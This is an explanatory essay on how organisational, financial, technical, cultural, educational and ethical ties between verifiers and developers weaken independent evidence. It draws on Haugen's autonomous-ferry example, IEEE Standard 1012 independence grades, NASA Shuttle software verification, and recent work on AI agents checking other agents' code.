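# Ties between verifiers and developers: how organisation, money, technology, culture, education and ethics weaken independent evidence

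## What a verifier does, and six ways it can be tied to a developer

Verification means producing evidence about whether a system meets its requirements. Engineers verify ship controls, flight software and, increasingly, AI models before anyone relies on them. The developer is the organisation or AI agent that builds the system, and the verifier is the organisation, person or program that produces the evidence. Developers nearly always check their own work, but buyers and regulators often want evidence from someone else as well, because a developer has reasons to hope its system is sound and people tend to overlook their own mistakes. The value of this additional evidence depends on how independent the verifier is of the developer. A tie is any way in which the verifier or its tools are attached to the developer or depend on it.

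A list of six such ties comes from shipping. In *The Importance of Assuring Algorithm-based Verification Agents* (2019), Odd Ivar Haugen asked what happens to safety evidence when software takes over part of a ship surveyor's job. Haugen worked at DNV GL (now DNV), a classification society, which writes technical rules for ships, checks ships against them, and issues the certificates shipowners need to operate. His employer therefore provided the kind of outside checking that the paper recommends, which is a possible conflict of interest but does not make the argument wrong.

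### A ferry, a canoe and a log

Haugen gives the example of a ferry that steers itself through coastal waters. When its sensors detect something floating ahead, the software has to classify it as a canoe or a log. The ferry can run over a log or change course, but it must not run over a canoe. The software has to classify the object correctly in every sea state and in all light and weather. The classifier may be a neural network, which learns from examples, so much of what it has learned does not appear in the code.

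The imaginary example illustrates a real difficulty. *Near-Shore Mapping for Detection and Tracking of Vessels* (2025) deals with autonomous ferries that use lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. On an imprecise map, a moored kayak blends into the dock. When the kayak pushes off, an approaching ferry may not detect that an object it had mapped as fixed is now moving into its path.

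Two kinds of verifier could check the ferry. One is an outside surveyor, who puts canoes and logs in its way, in the water or in a simulator, and records what it does. The other is a monitor, which is software that runs aboard all the time, reads the ferry's sensors and internal states, and warns when something looks unsafe. Suppose the maker of the ferry's navigation system also built the monitor.

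Shipowners have good reasons to like monitors. Surveys follow a fixed schedule. For dynamic positioning, the system that holds a ship in place with thrusters and propellers, the International Maritime Organization (IMO) calls for a survey every year and a full test at least every five years. The five-year survey requires drydocking and dismantling, which is expensive and can damage the equipment. Software also doesn't wear out as a propeller shaft does, and a local surveyor can hardly inspect an update by looking at it. Haugen calls the monitor a "digital surveyor" because it supplies some of the evidence that human surveyors used to supply.

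### Verification and validation

Much of the vocabulary comes from Standard 1012 of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). In the 2004 edition, IEEE (2005) defined verification as a process that provides objective evidence of whether software and its associated products conform to requirements, satisfy the relevant standards and complete each stage of development successfully. The international definition in *Verification (glossary)*, from the systems engineering reference work SEBoK, also requires "the provision of objective evidence".

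Validation is separate from verification and concerns whether the system solves the right problem and suits its intended use. Suppose a requirement states that the ferry must recognise a canoe at 200 metres in daylight. A ferry that does so passes verification but fails validation if the local canoe club trains after dark. Further checks against the requirement will never reveal that failure.

The verifier often has to decide what the requirement means before checking anything. The collision regulations at sea use terms such as "safe speed", "ample time" and "good seamanship". Vasanthan, van de Merwe and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Challenges of Building Trust in Autonomous Navigation Systems* that the drafters kept such terms flexible on purpose, so that the rules would fit many situations. Several research groups have tried to turn them into formulas, with only partial success.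 The rules for autonomous ships add another loose standard. DNV's *Ensuring the safety of autonomous shipping* describes class rules, in effect since January 2025, under which such vessels should be at least as safe as conventional ones, yet nobody has a good measure of how safely human navigators perform. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* presents a code with a similar aim, but it is non-mandatory and applies to cargo ships, so it doesn't cover a passenger ferry. When a verifier has to decide how many seconds count as "ample time", a tie to the developer may well lead it to accept fewer.

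### Who counts as a verifier

Haugen distinguishes producing evidence from examining it. He takes four conditions for a verification organisation from the 2016 edition of Standard 1012: it must specify the test procedures, test the system, use its own tools and follow up any failures. A party that watches someone else's test, or judges the results afterwards, is an assessor or a witness and produces no evidence of its own.

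The ferry's surveyor is a verifier if they write the canoe test, run it on a separate simulator and return to see whether the maker has fixed the misses, but a witness if they stand on the quay while the maker's engineers float their own canoe. Classification societies play both roles, depending on the activity and the part of the ship, so it is not very informative to say only that an outside body checked a vessel.

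The monitor changes the surveyor's role without anyone deciding that it should. If it generates the primary evidence that the ferry is safe, the maker has become the verifier, and a surveyor who reviews the monitor's output is only an assessor, even if the surveyor's title, office and fee stay the same.

This reading is stricter than the 2004 edition of the standard requires. In that edition, IEEE counted review, inspection and assessment as verification activities alongside testing, and assigned them to no particular organisation. But IEEE recognised the weakness of second-hand evidence. Where a project reuses old software and lacks the usual documents, the edition allows a checker to use the developer's own test results, but lists among the drawbacks that this is "not a totally independent analysis".

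It also matters who judges the result. Software testers call the judge of a test its oracle, and it can be a person or a program. The number of possible encounters at sea grows exponentially with the number of parameters, so people cannot evaluate them all by hand. Vasanthan and colleagues, who work at DNV, describe a prototype that generates traffic scenarios, simulates them, scores the ship's behaviour automatically, and then generates new scenarios in the areas where the ship did badly. Human testers set the process up, spot-check cases and look into odd results. Whoever writes the scoring program has a good deal of power over both the ship's score and what is tested next. If the program cannot distinguish a near miss with a canoe from a safe pass, a ferry that nearly hits one gets a good score, and the search moves elsewhere, so encounters with canoes are tested less than they would be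 with a better scorer.

A recent trial comes fairly close to the ferry case. *Robosys Validates VOYAGER AI Maritime Autonomy Software* (MarineLink, 2026) reported that Robosys Automation, a maker of navigation software, took part in tests at MARIN, a Dutch maritime research institute. MARIN ran 55 benchmark traffic scenarios from DNV in its own simulation environment. The scenarios and the simulator therefore both came from outside Robosys, which is most of what Haugen asks for. However, Robosys had contributed to MARIN's programme for developing the testbed. If that contribution extended to the simulator or the scoring, the condition that a verifier use its own tools is less securely met.

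### What a tie does to evidence

Haugen describes what a tie damages using three properties of evidence from Hawkins and Kelly's *A Structured Approach to Selecting and Justifying Software Safety Evidence*. The first is what a given type of evidence can show. Testing, for example, can reveal faults in a program but can never prove that none remain. The second is the quality of the particular instance, which depends on whether the testers had the right version of the software, covered enough conditions and made assumptions that hold for the real system. The third is trustworthiness, meaning confidence that the evidence provides what it appears to provide.

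Evidence about the ferry can easily be strong in one of these respects and weak in another. An afternoon of harbour trials is a limited type of evidence about how the ferry behaves over a whole year. A thorough trial is a poor instance of its type if it tested last year's software. A log of ten thousand correct classifications deserves no trust if the monitor accepts the ferry's own classification as the right answer.

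Hawkins and Kelly trace trustworthiness to the process that generates the evidence. They consider how each input to that process, such as people, tools, procedures and test cases, could go wrong. Their examples for functional testing include developers who carry out the tests themselves, which undermines confidence in the results, and unreliable tools, which may indicate a pass when the function is missing. Ties between verifiers and developers do most of their harm to trustworthiness. They can also reduce the quality of a particular instance of evidence, as when a verifier on friendly terms with the maker picks easy test cases. They hardly affect what a type of evidence can show. Haugen grants that a monitor can show more than a surveyor because it runs continuously. A shipowner who switches to the maker's monitor may therefore get evidence that can show more but is less trustworthy, and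 the gain is much easier to see than the loss.

Haugen calls evidence objective when it comes from a process that favours no party with time, money or prestige invested in the system. He follows the philosopher Guy Axtell in treating objectivity as a property of the process, not its product. A verifier can be objective without being indifferent. For example, a classification society wants ships to meet the safety goals of national authorities, which is not a defect, but it would be a defect if the society wanted a particular ferry to pass.

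Objectivity does not guarantee truth either. A surveyor with no link to the maker may test only on calm mornings and wrongly find the ferry safe. The maker's monitor may be right every time, but when it reports no problems, a reader can't tell from that record alone whether the ferry is safe or the monitor has the same blind spots as the ferry.

Haugen first claims that objectivity is one aspect of trustworthiness, which is right, but he overstates the case when he later concludes that an objective process makes the evidence trustworthy. Hawkins and Kelly's example also includes incompetent testers and test cases with the wrong expected output, and an impartial verifier can have both problems. Haugen is more convincing when he warns that people also trust authority, or a coherent story, without asking for evidence. One of his examples of empty authority is an expert from a classification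 society with about 150 years of successful history.

### Where the list of six comes from

Haugen lists the six ties in two sentences of his paper. In the first, he writes that dependence and attachment can be organisational, financial or technological, and cites the 2016 edition of Standard 1012. In the second, he adds that cultural, educational and ethical or moral attachments can also influence independence, but he gives no source, definition or example for these three. He later mentions loyalty, shared values and common tools in a passage on bias, but does not sort them under the six headings.

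Even the first three terms are a paraphrase of the standard, which uses the words "managerial", "financial" and "technical", and applies "technical" to the verifier's staff as well as its tools. IEEE (2025) has since replaced the edition that Haugen cites with Standard 1012-2024, which came out in August 2025. The engineering standard supports only these first three ties. The cultural, educational and ethical ties rest on one sentence in a conference paper, so the evidence for them has to come from elsewhere, though this is no reason to dismiss them.

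Since Haugen left all six undefined, the definitions below are working ones, with invented examples from the ferry.

| Tie | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational | The verifier belongs to the developer's organisation or answers to its managers. | The surveyor reports to the maker's head of engineering, who decides which tests to run. |
| Financial | The verifier's income or budget depends on the developer. | The maker chooses the survey firm, pays its fee and can choose another next year. |
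| Technological | The verifier relies on tools, data or models that the developer made or also uses. | The monitor learned to recognise canoes from the same images as the ferry's classifier. |
| Cultural | The verifier and the developer share working habits and assumptions. | Both come from offshore shipping, and neither thinks of testing for paddlers. |
| Educational | The verifier and the developer have the same training or schooling. | Both learned the same method of obstacle detection and miss the same weakness in it. |
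| Ethical or moral | Loyalty, obligation or shared values make the verifier reluctant to find against the developer. | The surveyor softens a finding that would embarrass a former mentor at the maker. |

A single arrangement can involve several of these ties. The maker's own staff built the monitor, on the maker's budget and probably with the maker's data, and they brought their habits and training to the work. Being outside the company frees the surveyor only from the organisational tie in the first row of the table. The surveyor may still depend on the maker's fee, use the maker's simulator or have taken the same courses as its engineers.

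On one view, a verifier is independent when it controls its own staff, decisions and money. On another, it is independent when it examines the system from a different viewpoint than the developer. On a third, statistical view, it is independent to the extent that it does not make mistakes on the same cases as the developer.

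## Independence as control over staff, decisions and money

A shipowner who wants an independent check of a self-steering ferry can require in the contract that nobody on the survey team worked on the ferry, that the surveyor picks the tests without asking the maker, that owner and maker receive the results on the same day, and that the maker has no control over the survey budget. Anyone with the staff list, the test plan, the emails and the accounts can check whether the parties kept to these terms. A clause telling the surveyor to be objective would be of little use, since nobody can inspect a surveyor's motives. On this view, a verifier is independent if arrangements like these four are in place.

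Giving verifiers control over their own staff, decisions and money is useful in practice because an owner can check these arrangements before testing begins, whereas the errors a verifier overlooks come to light much later, if ever. The arrangements also make independence depend less on the verifier's character. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993), an expert review of how NASA checked the Shuttle's software, describes verifiers who work beside the developers and under the same managers. Without outside management or money, whatever independence they have comes from their own diligence and integrity. A verifier in that position can still report an error the developers missed, but doing so takes much more courage than it would under a contract with the owner.

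### The three parameters

Engineers call this kind of checking independent verification and validation. IEEE defines it in an annex to Standard 1012 by three parameters: technical, managerial and financial independence. IEEE charges for the standard, but the National Research Council's definitions are free to read and differ from IEEE's in only a few places.

Technical independence requires that the verifier's staff had no part in developing the system. They must work out, without the developers' influence, what problem the system should solve and how it solves it, because a fresh view helps them catch subtle errors that the developers' tests and reviews miss. They should also use their own test and analysis tools. Where a separate version would cost too much, as with some simulators, they may share the developers' tool, but they should test it first in case it hides errors.

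*The Role of Independent V&V in Upstream Software Development Processes* (Easterbrook, 1996) gives an example from the Space Station. The developers had described in English prose how the software should recover from faults on a communications line. The verifiers found the string of "ands" and "ors" very hard to interpret, so they rebuilt the conditions as a logic table and ran a consistency checker on a formal version of it. For some combinations of conditions, the requirements called for more than one recovery action. The software had to carry out its tests in the order the document listed them, but the document never stated this. The developers may have taken the order for granted. The verifiers recommended that the developers use such tables too, but they generally did not let their own versions replace the developers' specification, because they would then have drifted into development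 and ended up checking their own work.

Managerial independence places the verifier outside both the company that writes the software and the programme that runs the project. The verifier decides what to examine, how and when to examine it, and which problems to pursue, within the project's overall schedule. It reports its findings to the developers and the project's managers at the same time. IEEE's 2004 edition adds that the verifier must be able to submit these findings without the development group's prior approval and without direct or indirect pressure from that group. A ferry surveyor who needs the maker's engineers to approve each draft fails this condition, even if the engineers change nothing.

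Financial independence means that the developer does not control the verifier's budget. Otherwise the developer could divert the money before the verifier has finished, or threaten to do so as a form of pressure. The money can still come from the developer. The ferry's maker could pay the whole cost of the survey into an account run by the port authority, and the surveyor would still be financially independent in this sense. The definition also doesn't address any influence the maker has over a surveyor who controls this year's budget but hopes to be hired again next year.

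In practice the parameters depend on each other. Freedom to choose tests is of little use without the money to run them, and a team can hardly form its own understanding if the developer's managers decide which documents it sees.

### Five forms and their grades

Few projects fully satisfy all three parameters. IEEE's 2004 edition describes the five most common arrangements and grades each parameter as rigorous, conditional or minimal.

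| Form | Who verifies | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | An organisation separate from the developer | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | A separate organisation that reports to the prime integrator, which manages the whole project | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | An organisation with its own management and budget that works side by side with the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
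| Internal | The developer's own staff, preferably people who did not build the system | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | The developer's own staff, working beside the development team and checking mainly that it follows procedures | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

The classical form requires the verifier to answer to a part of the customer's organisation that is not directly involved in the development, but it doesn't require two companies. The National Research Council gives the example of the US Navy's Trident submarine programme, in which one naval laboratory wrote the software and another verified it.

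IEEE added the integrated form in 2004; the National Research Council had listed only the other four. The integrated form is meant to get findings to developers quickly, and IEEE accepts some loss of technical independence in exchange. IEEE also describes the verifier and developer organisations as interdependent, with the success of each closely tied to the other's. This is odd for an independent verifier, because one that succeeds when the developer succeeds has a stake in the system, even if it has its own managers and budget.

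### Why the highest integrity level calls for the classical form

IEEE links the forms to four integrity levels, which depend on how severe the consequences of an error could be and how often the system is in a state that contributes to the error. According to IEEE, software at level 4, the highest, generally needs classical verification, while the modified form is appropriate at level 3.

Running over a canoe could kill someone, which counts as a catastrophic consequence. Under the scheme, the ferry's classifier belongs at level 4 if the ferry meets canoes regularly, at either 4 or 3 if it meets them occasionally, and at level 3 if it meets them infrequently. An estimate of how many people paddle in the harbour could therefore decide whether the surveyor may report to the company managing the project, so it matters who makes that estimate.

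The strictest form is kept for the highest level partly for economic reasons. A separate verifier costs money and has to learn the system from scratch, which is hard to justify for software that can only cause inconvenience. For the Shuttle, Easterbrook puts the cost of independent software verification at about $3.2 million a year and the cost of replacing an orbiter at about $2 billion. On these figures, verification pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of losing an orbiter by 0.16 percentage points, without counting the loss of the crew. Showing that it does so is much harder. Easterbrook reports that earlier studies found verification saved several times its cost, but that these studies had serious methodological problems. He also reports that there was no accepted way to measure how effective a particular contract was.

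The other reason is that pressure on the verifier tends to grow with the stakes. The National Research Council recommends more checking when an undetected error would be costly, especially if the software has changed a lot and deadlines are critical, but warns that tight deadlines and budgets can push managers to cut verification. The classical form takes the decision about how much verification to buy away from the project manager, who is badly placed to make it when late and over budget.

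### Who controls the budget in the modified form?

The 1993 and 2004 accounts disagree about money in the modified form. IEEE grades the verifier's financial independence as rigorous because the verifier has a separate budget. The National Research Council concludes that the verifier lacks complete technical and managerial independence, because one organisation within the prime integrator directs and funds both the verifier and the developers. The Council accepts that the verifier has some independence of both kinds, because it is a separate company with its own contract.

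The disagreement comes from looking at different features of the same budget. A separate budget makes it harder for a manager to spend the verifier's money on late code, but the integrator can still set a small budget or cut it the following year. IEEE's definition requires an organisation independent of the developer to control the money, yet IEEE also assumes that the prime integrator does some or all of the development. A grade of "conditional" would fit that definition better.

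The definitions also differ on who may control the verifier's budget. The National Research Council's 1993 definition requires control to lie outside both the contractor and the programme that develop the system. The 2004 edition requires only that it lie outside the development organisation. This matters when the prime integrator is the customer, who may write no code but still has a launch date to meet. A verifier funded by such a customer could count as financially independent under the 2004 wording but not the 1993 wording.

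### The Shuttle's safety office

The Shuttle programme's verifiers had different degrees of independence from its developers. At IBM, one of the software contractors, the developers and the internal verification team reported to different parts of the company. NASA also hired two outside firms, Intermetrics and Smith Advanced Technology, which reported to NASA at the same level as the development contractors. The National Research Council classes this arrangement as the modified form of independence. Intermetrics concentrated on the software for ascent and descent, and examined other parts only occasionally, after the programme had identified them as pressing. A verifier with full managerial independence would have decided for itself which parts to examine.

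The Safety, Reliability and Quality Assurance Office at NASA's Johnson Space Center reported to the director of the centre and not to the Shuttle programme, so the National Research Council considered it managerially independent. But part of the money for its verification work came from the Shuttle Program Office, so it was not financially independent of the programme.

Suppose this office wanted to analyse a piece of landing software that the programme's managers regarded as finished. The managers could not order it to stop, because it did not work for them, but they could decline to fund the analysis. The office could then use other money, such as its funds from NASA headquarters, or take the matter to the centre's director. How much the tie mattered would depend on the programme's share of the office's funding and on how much work the office could do without that money. The arrangement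 does not show that anyone ever used the money in this way. But the organisation chart alone would not reveal the possibility, which is a good reason to grade control of money separately from control of decisions.

The case also shows a gap in the five forms, none of which describes an office with full control over its decisions but only partial control over its money. In IEEE's table, financial independence falls below rigorous only when the other two parameters do too. The safety office's budget could still satisfy the 2004 wording if only IBM counts as the developer, because the Shuttle Program Office would then be outside the development organisation.

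NASA's headquarters safety office gave the National Research Council a simpler definition, under which a verifier is independent if it is neither the developer nor the acquirer of the software. Read literally, this definition includes Intermetrics, even though it took its direction from the programme, and excludes the safety office, because it was part of NASA, the acquirer. The three parameters describe both cases better. The National Research Council also described a stricter option, in which the outside firm would report to a group entirely outside the programme, such as the headquarters safety office. The Air Force and Navy sometimes used this option, but the Shuttle programme did not.

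### Later editions and the nuclear regulator

Standard 1012 began in 1986 as a standard for verification plans, and IEEE revised it in 1998 and 2004. The next edition widened the title from software to systems, and its contents list (IEEE, 2012) still includes an annex defining independent verification. The 2016 edition (IEEE, 2017), which Haugen cites, added hardware to the title. IEEE approved the current edition, Standard 1012-2024, in November 2024 and published it nine months later.

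It is unclear from public records whether the annex changed in the current edition. IEEE's catalogue entry lists independent verification and validation among the keywords but describes no revision of the definitions or grades. The table above therefore gives the 2004 grades, which anyone writing a contract today should check against the current text. The basic division has lasted in NASA's software handbook, which divides independence into technical, managerial and cost layers.

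IEEE labels the independence annex "informative" in every edition from 2004 on whose contents list is public, so the annex explains and advises but sets no requirements. Even the requirement to use the classical form at level 4 generally comes from regulations and other standards, according to IEEE. A developer can therefore follow the standard and still use an embedded verifier, unless a regulator or customer demands more.

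A regulator can give IEEE Standard 1012 more force by endorsing it, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done. An early Commission guide endorsed the 1986 edition, with exceptions, for software in the safety systems of nuclear plants. *Verification, Validation, Reviews, and Audits for Digital Computer Software* (2013), a notice from August of that year, announced a revised guide that endorses the 2004 edition "with clarifications and exceptions". The notice leaves the details, including any about independence, to the guide. Endorsement means that the regulator's staff accept the standard's methods as a way to show compliance with its rules, but it doesn't oblige every plant to adopt them. Existing licence holders may keep to earlier versions of the guide if their licences refer to them, and the Commission stated that it had no intention of imposing the new one on them. IEEE had already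 replaced the 2004 edition in 2012. Someone who reads that a plant's software meets Standard 1012 should therefore ask which edition it meets and what else the regulator required.

### Where the grades and contracts fall short

The grades rank the arrangements but don't measure how far apart they are, so any conversion into scores depends on an arbitrary choice of points. With two points for rigorous, one for conditional and none for minimal, the classical form scores 6, the modified and integrated forms 5, the internal form 3 and the embedded form 0. If rigorous is worth three points instead, the internal form drops from half the classical score to a third. The grades also don't establish whether the modified or the integrated form is better. Each has one conditional grade, on a different parameter, so the answer depends on whether interference by managers or verifiers coming to think like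 the developers is the greater risk for a particular project.

IEEE doesn't explain what condition a "conditional" grade depends on. Under the internal form, the development group controls the verifier's budget. Financial independence is meant to prevent this, yet IEEE grades it as conditional rather than minimal. IEEE also attributes the loss of managerial independence partly to common tools and analysis procedures, which seem to belong under technical independence.

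A more serious problem is that some of the influences IEEE describes do not depend on the arrangements that a contract controls. IEEE warns that an internal verifier may overlook errors because it makes the same assumptions as the developers, and that peer pressure may affect how aggressively it examines the software. The National Research Council adds a shared corporate culture and the risk that verifiers unknowingly approve a faulty group decision. Moving the budget to another department would not change what the verifiers assume or whose good opinion they value. IEEE mentions these problems among the developer's own staff, but outside verifiers can have them too.

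A contract also cannot make anyone act on a finding. Easterbrook reports that when verifiers and developers at NASA disagreed, the verifiers told their own manager, who took the matter up with the developers' manager. If that failed, a manager on the customer's side could take it to the board that approved changes, and after that it could go to senior committees inside and outside NASA. Each stage could take several months. The verifiers usually had to explain a detailed technical risk to senior managers with little experience of software, while the argument against them was simply that a fix would cost money. Easterbrook concludes that verifiers need a credible advocate within the customer's organisation. He also observes that they inevitably get less access to the developers than they would like, because every meeting takes up the developers' time. A verifier could have rigorous grades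 on all three parameters and still receive documents late and struggle to have its findings taken seriously.

### Carrying the parameters over to AI agents

Staff and salaries do not mean quite the same thing when AI agents write and check software, so Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, adapt technical, managerial and financial independence to agents. A verifying agent is technically independent if it does not share the building agent's conversation, reasoning or files, and it may also run on a different model. Managerial independence requires that the building agent's control loop cannot start, configure or stop the verifier. They replace financial independence with independence of incentives, which means that nobody should reward the verifier for the builder's success. They recommend that organisations specify and audit all three, as they would for critical software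 written by people.

An auditor can inspect an agent's files, permissions and reward much as they would a staff list and a budget, so the translation keeps the view's main attraction. Sion and April also tested part of it. An AI agent wrote three small software services and its own tests for them. A second agent, running on the same model but without access to the first agent's conversation, wrote further tests, initially from the specification alone and then with the code in view. The researchers then ran both sets of tests on versions of the services containing 46 deliberate faults in total. On average, the first agent's tests caught 85% of the faults and the second agent's caught 95%. The second agent did better on 11 faults, worse on one and the same on the other 34. The first agent's services were correct in every run, but its tests left some of their behaviour unchecked.

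This is useful evidence for the fresh viewpoint, but part of the gain may come from more testing rather than from separation. The verifier did extra work after the builder had finished, including writing tests aimed at small changes to the code that its earlier tests had missed. The study had no condition in which the builder did the same extra work. It also did not vary who controlled the verifier or what the verifier was rewarded for, so it does not test the managerial and incentive parameters.

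Ghanem (2026) raises a harder problem for this view in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*. Two organisations with separate staff, managers and budgets can license the same AI model, one to write software and the other to check it. Ghanem argues that they meet the standard but share the model's blind spots, though he acknowledges that nobody has yet measured this across building, defending and testing together. The IEEE standard partly addresses the problem, because a shared model is a shared tool and verifiers are supposed to test shared tools before relying on them. But the 2004 edition exempts off-the-shelf tools with a long history of use, and a popular commercial model might soon qualify for that exemption.

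Ghanem still thinks the parameters are worth applying to human reviewers, for whom IEEE designed them. But a reviewer who reads the machine's verdict before forming their own view may lose much of the independence that the contract was supposed to secure, even if they come from a separate organisation and have a protected budget.

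## Independence as a different view of the system

Suppose the shipowner's contract works as intended, but the surveyors come from the same offshore trade as the maker's engineers, where canoes are rare. They spend a week testing the ferry against supply ships, buoys and drifting logs. Nobody puts pressure on them, and the ferry passes, but the owner still has no evidence about how it handles canoes.

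If independence means looking at a system differently from its developer, these surveyors were not independent enough. Developers design a system around assumptions about the conditions it will operate in, and they tend to test it against the same assumptions. A verifier who shares those assumptions will probably leave out the same cases, whoever pays for the work. More money would buy more of the same tests against supply ships. Honesty and courage don't help much either, because people can't report a danger they haven't thought of.

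Vasanthan and colleagues point out that an autonomous ship navigation system can do only what its developers know how to build in, and that their knowledge often differs from a navigator's. A human navigator can improvise when something unexpected appears, but the software may fail to detect it unless someone designed it to. Outside testers can ignore the code and judge only how the ship behaves. They can also take their test cases from documented collisions and from weaknesses they have seen before, so that their tests rest on different knowledge from the design.

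### Insiders and outsiders

Haugen makes this case with two terms from the social sciences. An emic study explains a group through its own concepts, while an etic study describes it from outside, using reference points that apply to any group. In verification, an insider (emic) check uses the developer's viewpoint and an outsider (etic) check uses a different one. The maker's engineers might report how often the ferry classified objects correctly under their own categories. An outsider might ignore those categories and measure how close the ferry came to everything in the water.

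He defines "insider" and "outsider" in two ways without saying so. For software he defines them by viewpoint, but for verification in general he defines them by organisation, so that any check by the developer is an insider check and any check by an independent organisation is an outsider one. The two definitions can classify the same person differently. A surveyor from a separate firm who thinks like the maker's engineers is an outsider only by organisation, and a keen kayaker on the maker's staff may be an outsider only by viewpoint. The definition by viewpoint is more useful, because the other mostly repeats the idea of independence as control.

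### Where the shared view comes from

Haugen divides the biases that threaten objective evidence into cognitive and societal ones. Cognitive biases are flaws in human thinking, such as confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes. Societal biases come from pressure by managers, organisations or whoever controls the money. Following the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, he holds that people cannot rid themselves of cognitive biases, but that societal biases may be easier to see and therefore to restrain.

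This is a good reason to want more than control over staff and budgets, which mainly restrains societal biases. Cognitive and societal biases also interact. Groupthink, in which members of a group agree without really examining the question, grows among people who share an employer and its values. Moving verification to another organisation may therefore reduce a cognitive bias as well as a societal one, but only if the people there think differently.

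He traces how biases get into software using three categories that Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum published in 1996. Pre-existing bias exists before anyone writes the program. He includes cognitive and societal biases here, as well as the personal leanings of influential designers. Technical bias comes from tools and algorithms, and he is concerned with those that the developer uses for both the system and its verifier. Emergent bias arises once people start using the program.

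On the ferry, pre-existing bias might lead the maker's engineers to collect few pictures of paddlers for either the classifier or the monitor, because they think paddlers are rare. Technical bias would arise if both programs relied on the same image filter and it removed low objects in strong glare. Emergent bias could develop if the monitor kept learning at sea through a winter without canoes and came to treat an empty harbour as normal.

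He sets emergent bias aside, which leaves a gap because some of the monitors he has in mind keep learning in service. An outsider could examine such a monitor thoroughly and still know little about how it behaves a few months later.

### Software that produces evidence

Haugen thinks an owner who doubts a human surveyor can easily examine the surveyor's expertise, tools, methods and links to the maker, but he sees no comparable way to question a neural network whose workings are hidden. He also thinks verification software is turning from a tool into an agent. Engineers used to understand and fully control their tools, which did only a few things, but now they depend on programs that make decisions they cannot follow. He notes that aviation's detailed guidance on qualifying software tools does not treat a tool's role as a verifier as a central concern.

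He calls such a program an algorithm-based verification agent, or algorithmic verifier. People decide what it ranks, filters and classifies, and which data it learns from, so its makers' view of the system can influence every test. He contrasts a stethoscope, which reveals more or less what is there, with toy binoculars that have cheerful pictures inside. When one organisation builds both the system and the algorithmic verifier, shared biases can hide serious flaws, much as they can when people check their own work, but the effect is harder to notice.

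In the first of his three examples, a program generates artificial test data for a neural network, because developers often have too little data, use most of it for training, and have few records of rare dangerous events. The program groups similar records into clusters, takes a representative of each cluster, and generates new, statistically related cases. The designers choose the similarity measure, the clustering method, the number of clusters and the case that represents each one. If their measure depends mainly on an object's size and height above the water, canoes and logs may end up in one cluster. If a log then represents that cluster, the new test data may contain hardly any canoes.

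The second example is a genetic algorithm, which searches for hard test cases by a process modelled on evolution. It scores a batch of cases, keeps those with high scores, and combines and alters them to produce the next batch. Here a high score means the ship came close to a wrong decision. Designers have to set realistic limits for the search. Haugen suggests that a canoe will seldom keep up more than about 11 knots, the average speed of the 200-metre world record, but asks what happens when more than one person is paddling. A designer who thinks only of solo canoeists may set the limit too low, and the search will never include a fast crew boat.

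Designers also choose the scoring formula and the software probes that feed it data from inside the ship's detection and decision functions. He proposes searching around the point where a ship's duty under the collision rules changes from holding its course to giving way, because mistakes are likely there. If the maker instead scored each case by how unsure the classifier is, the search would miss cases in which the ferry's classifier labels a canoe as a log with high confidence.

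His third example is the safety monitor aboard a running ship. A simple monitor measures one physical property and warns when it passes a limit, so its designers mainly have to choose the limit. A more complex monitor infers how safe the whole ship is from many seemingly unrelated measurements, perhaps with a neural network. Its designers have to decide which past voyages count as safe. If they include every voyage that ended without a collision, the monitor may learn that passing a metre from a canoe is normal.

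Only the monitor clearly meets Haugen's definition of a verifier as a producer of evidence. The other two programs supply inputs, and someone still has to run the tests and judge the results. Haugen also calls the genetic search an algorithmic verifier, but the choice of inputs matters more than the label, because nobody will have evidence about an encounter that the program never generates.

### Let an outsider build it, or let an outsider check it

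Haugen offers two remedies. Either an independent organisation builds and controls the algorithmic verifier, or the developer builds it and an outsider verifies it before anyone relies on its evidence.

The first remedy is fairly simple for a program that generates tests in a simulator, because the program never touches a working ship. He acknowledges that a monitor aboard a running ferry is harder. An outsider's program might interfere with the controls, and even uncertainty about this may be unacceptable. Adding the monitor to the running system also makes it difficult to tell where the control system ends, which undermines the supplier's responsibility. If the ferry hits a canoe, for example, the supplier could blame a monitor that it neither built nor wanted.

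Human operators watch for situations that the ship cannot handle so that they can take over, and the monitor can also take on part of this job by doing the watching. He wonders whether suppliers would then put less effort into making the ship itself robust, but leaves the question open.

Trade secrets are another obstacle, because the monitor may need internal data that the supplier regards as confidential. He suggests that classification societies' rules could require suppliers to provide a standard connection for any outside monitor. This would give outsiders access, but if the connection passes on only the ferry's list of detected objects, the monitor cannot detect a canoe that the ferry missed. For that, it would need the raw sensor data or a camera of its own.

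With the second remedy, the supplier keeps its secrets from rival toolmakers and remains responsible for everything aboard. However, the outsider's evidence is now about the monitor, and someone has to infer from it how safe the ferry is. Haugen calls this "indirect primary evidence" and does not settle how strongly it supports a claim about the ferry. He concedes that nobody can guarantee that such a monitor is correct, and that its reliability is as hard to estimate as a person's. As a starting point, he offers four published frameworks for examining algorithms. They include questions about training data, thresholds and known failures, and methods such as reverse engineering the program or interviewing its designers. They help find biases but contain no rule for deciding when a monitor is good enough.

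### A digital survey aboard the *Deep Star*

In 2022 DNV accepted an arrangement fairly close to the digital surveyor. DNV's *TechnipFMC in debut project for data-driven verification of DP systems* describes an annual programme of about 95 tests of the dynamic positioning system on the *Deep Star*, a construction support vessel. A surveyor or consultant used to spend several days aboard for such trials. On the *Deep Star*, the crew can run the tests whenever the ship is on standby, a program from Kongsberg Maritime collects the data, and a surveyor ashore plays back the data and judges the results.

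DNV requires that the crew cannot alter or filter the data and that the surveyor can see bad results as well as good ones. These requirements protect the evidence against tampering, but not against a blind spot in the program. A DNV specialist warned of "drowning in data", and the partners spent a lot of time tuning the program to pick out the most relevant data for each test. A developer's view can influence which data are considered relevant.

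DNV also gave the program an approval in principle, which it describes as an independent assessment confirming that a design is feasible and faces no significant obstacles. That is a much weaker check than verifying the finished program for shared biases, although the class rules add requirements for data quality and security. According to DNV's account of an earlier pilot, Kongsberg credited DNV with an important part in developing the criteria for digital trials. DNV's involvement probably brought in a second viewpoint, but it also meant that DNV was assessing something it had helped to shape.

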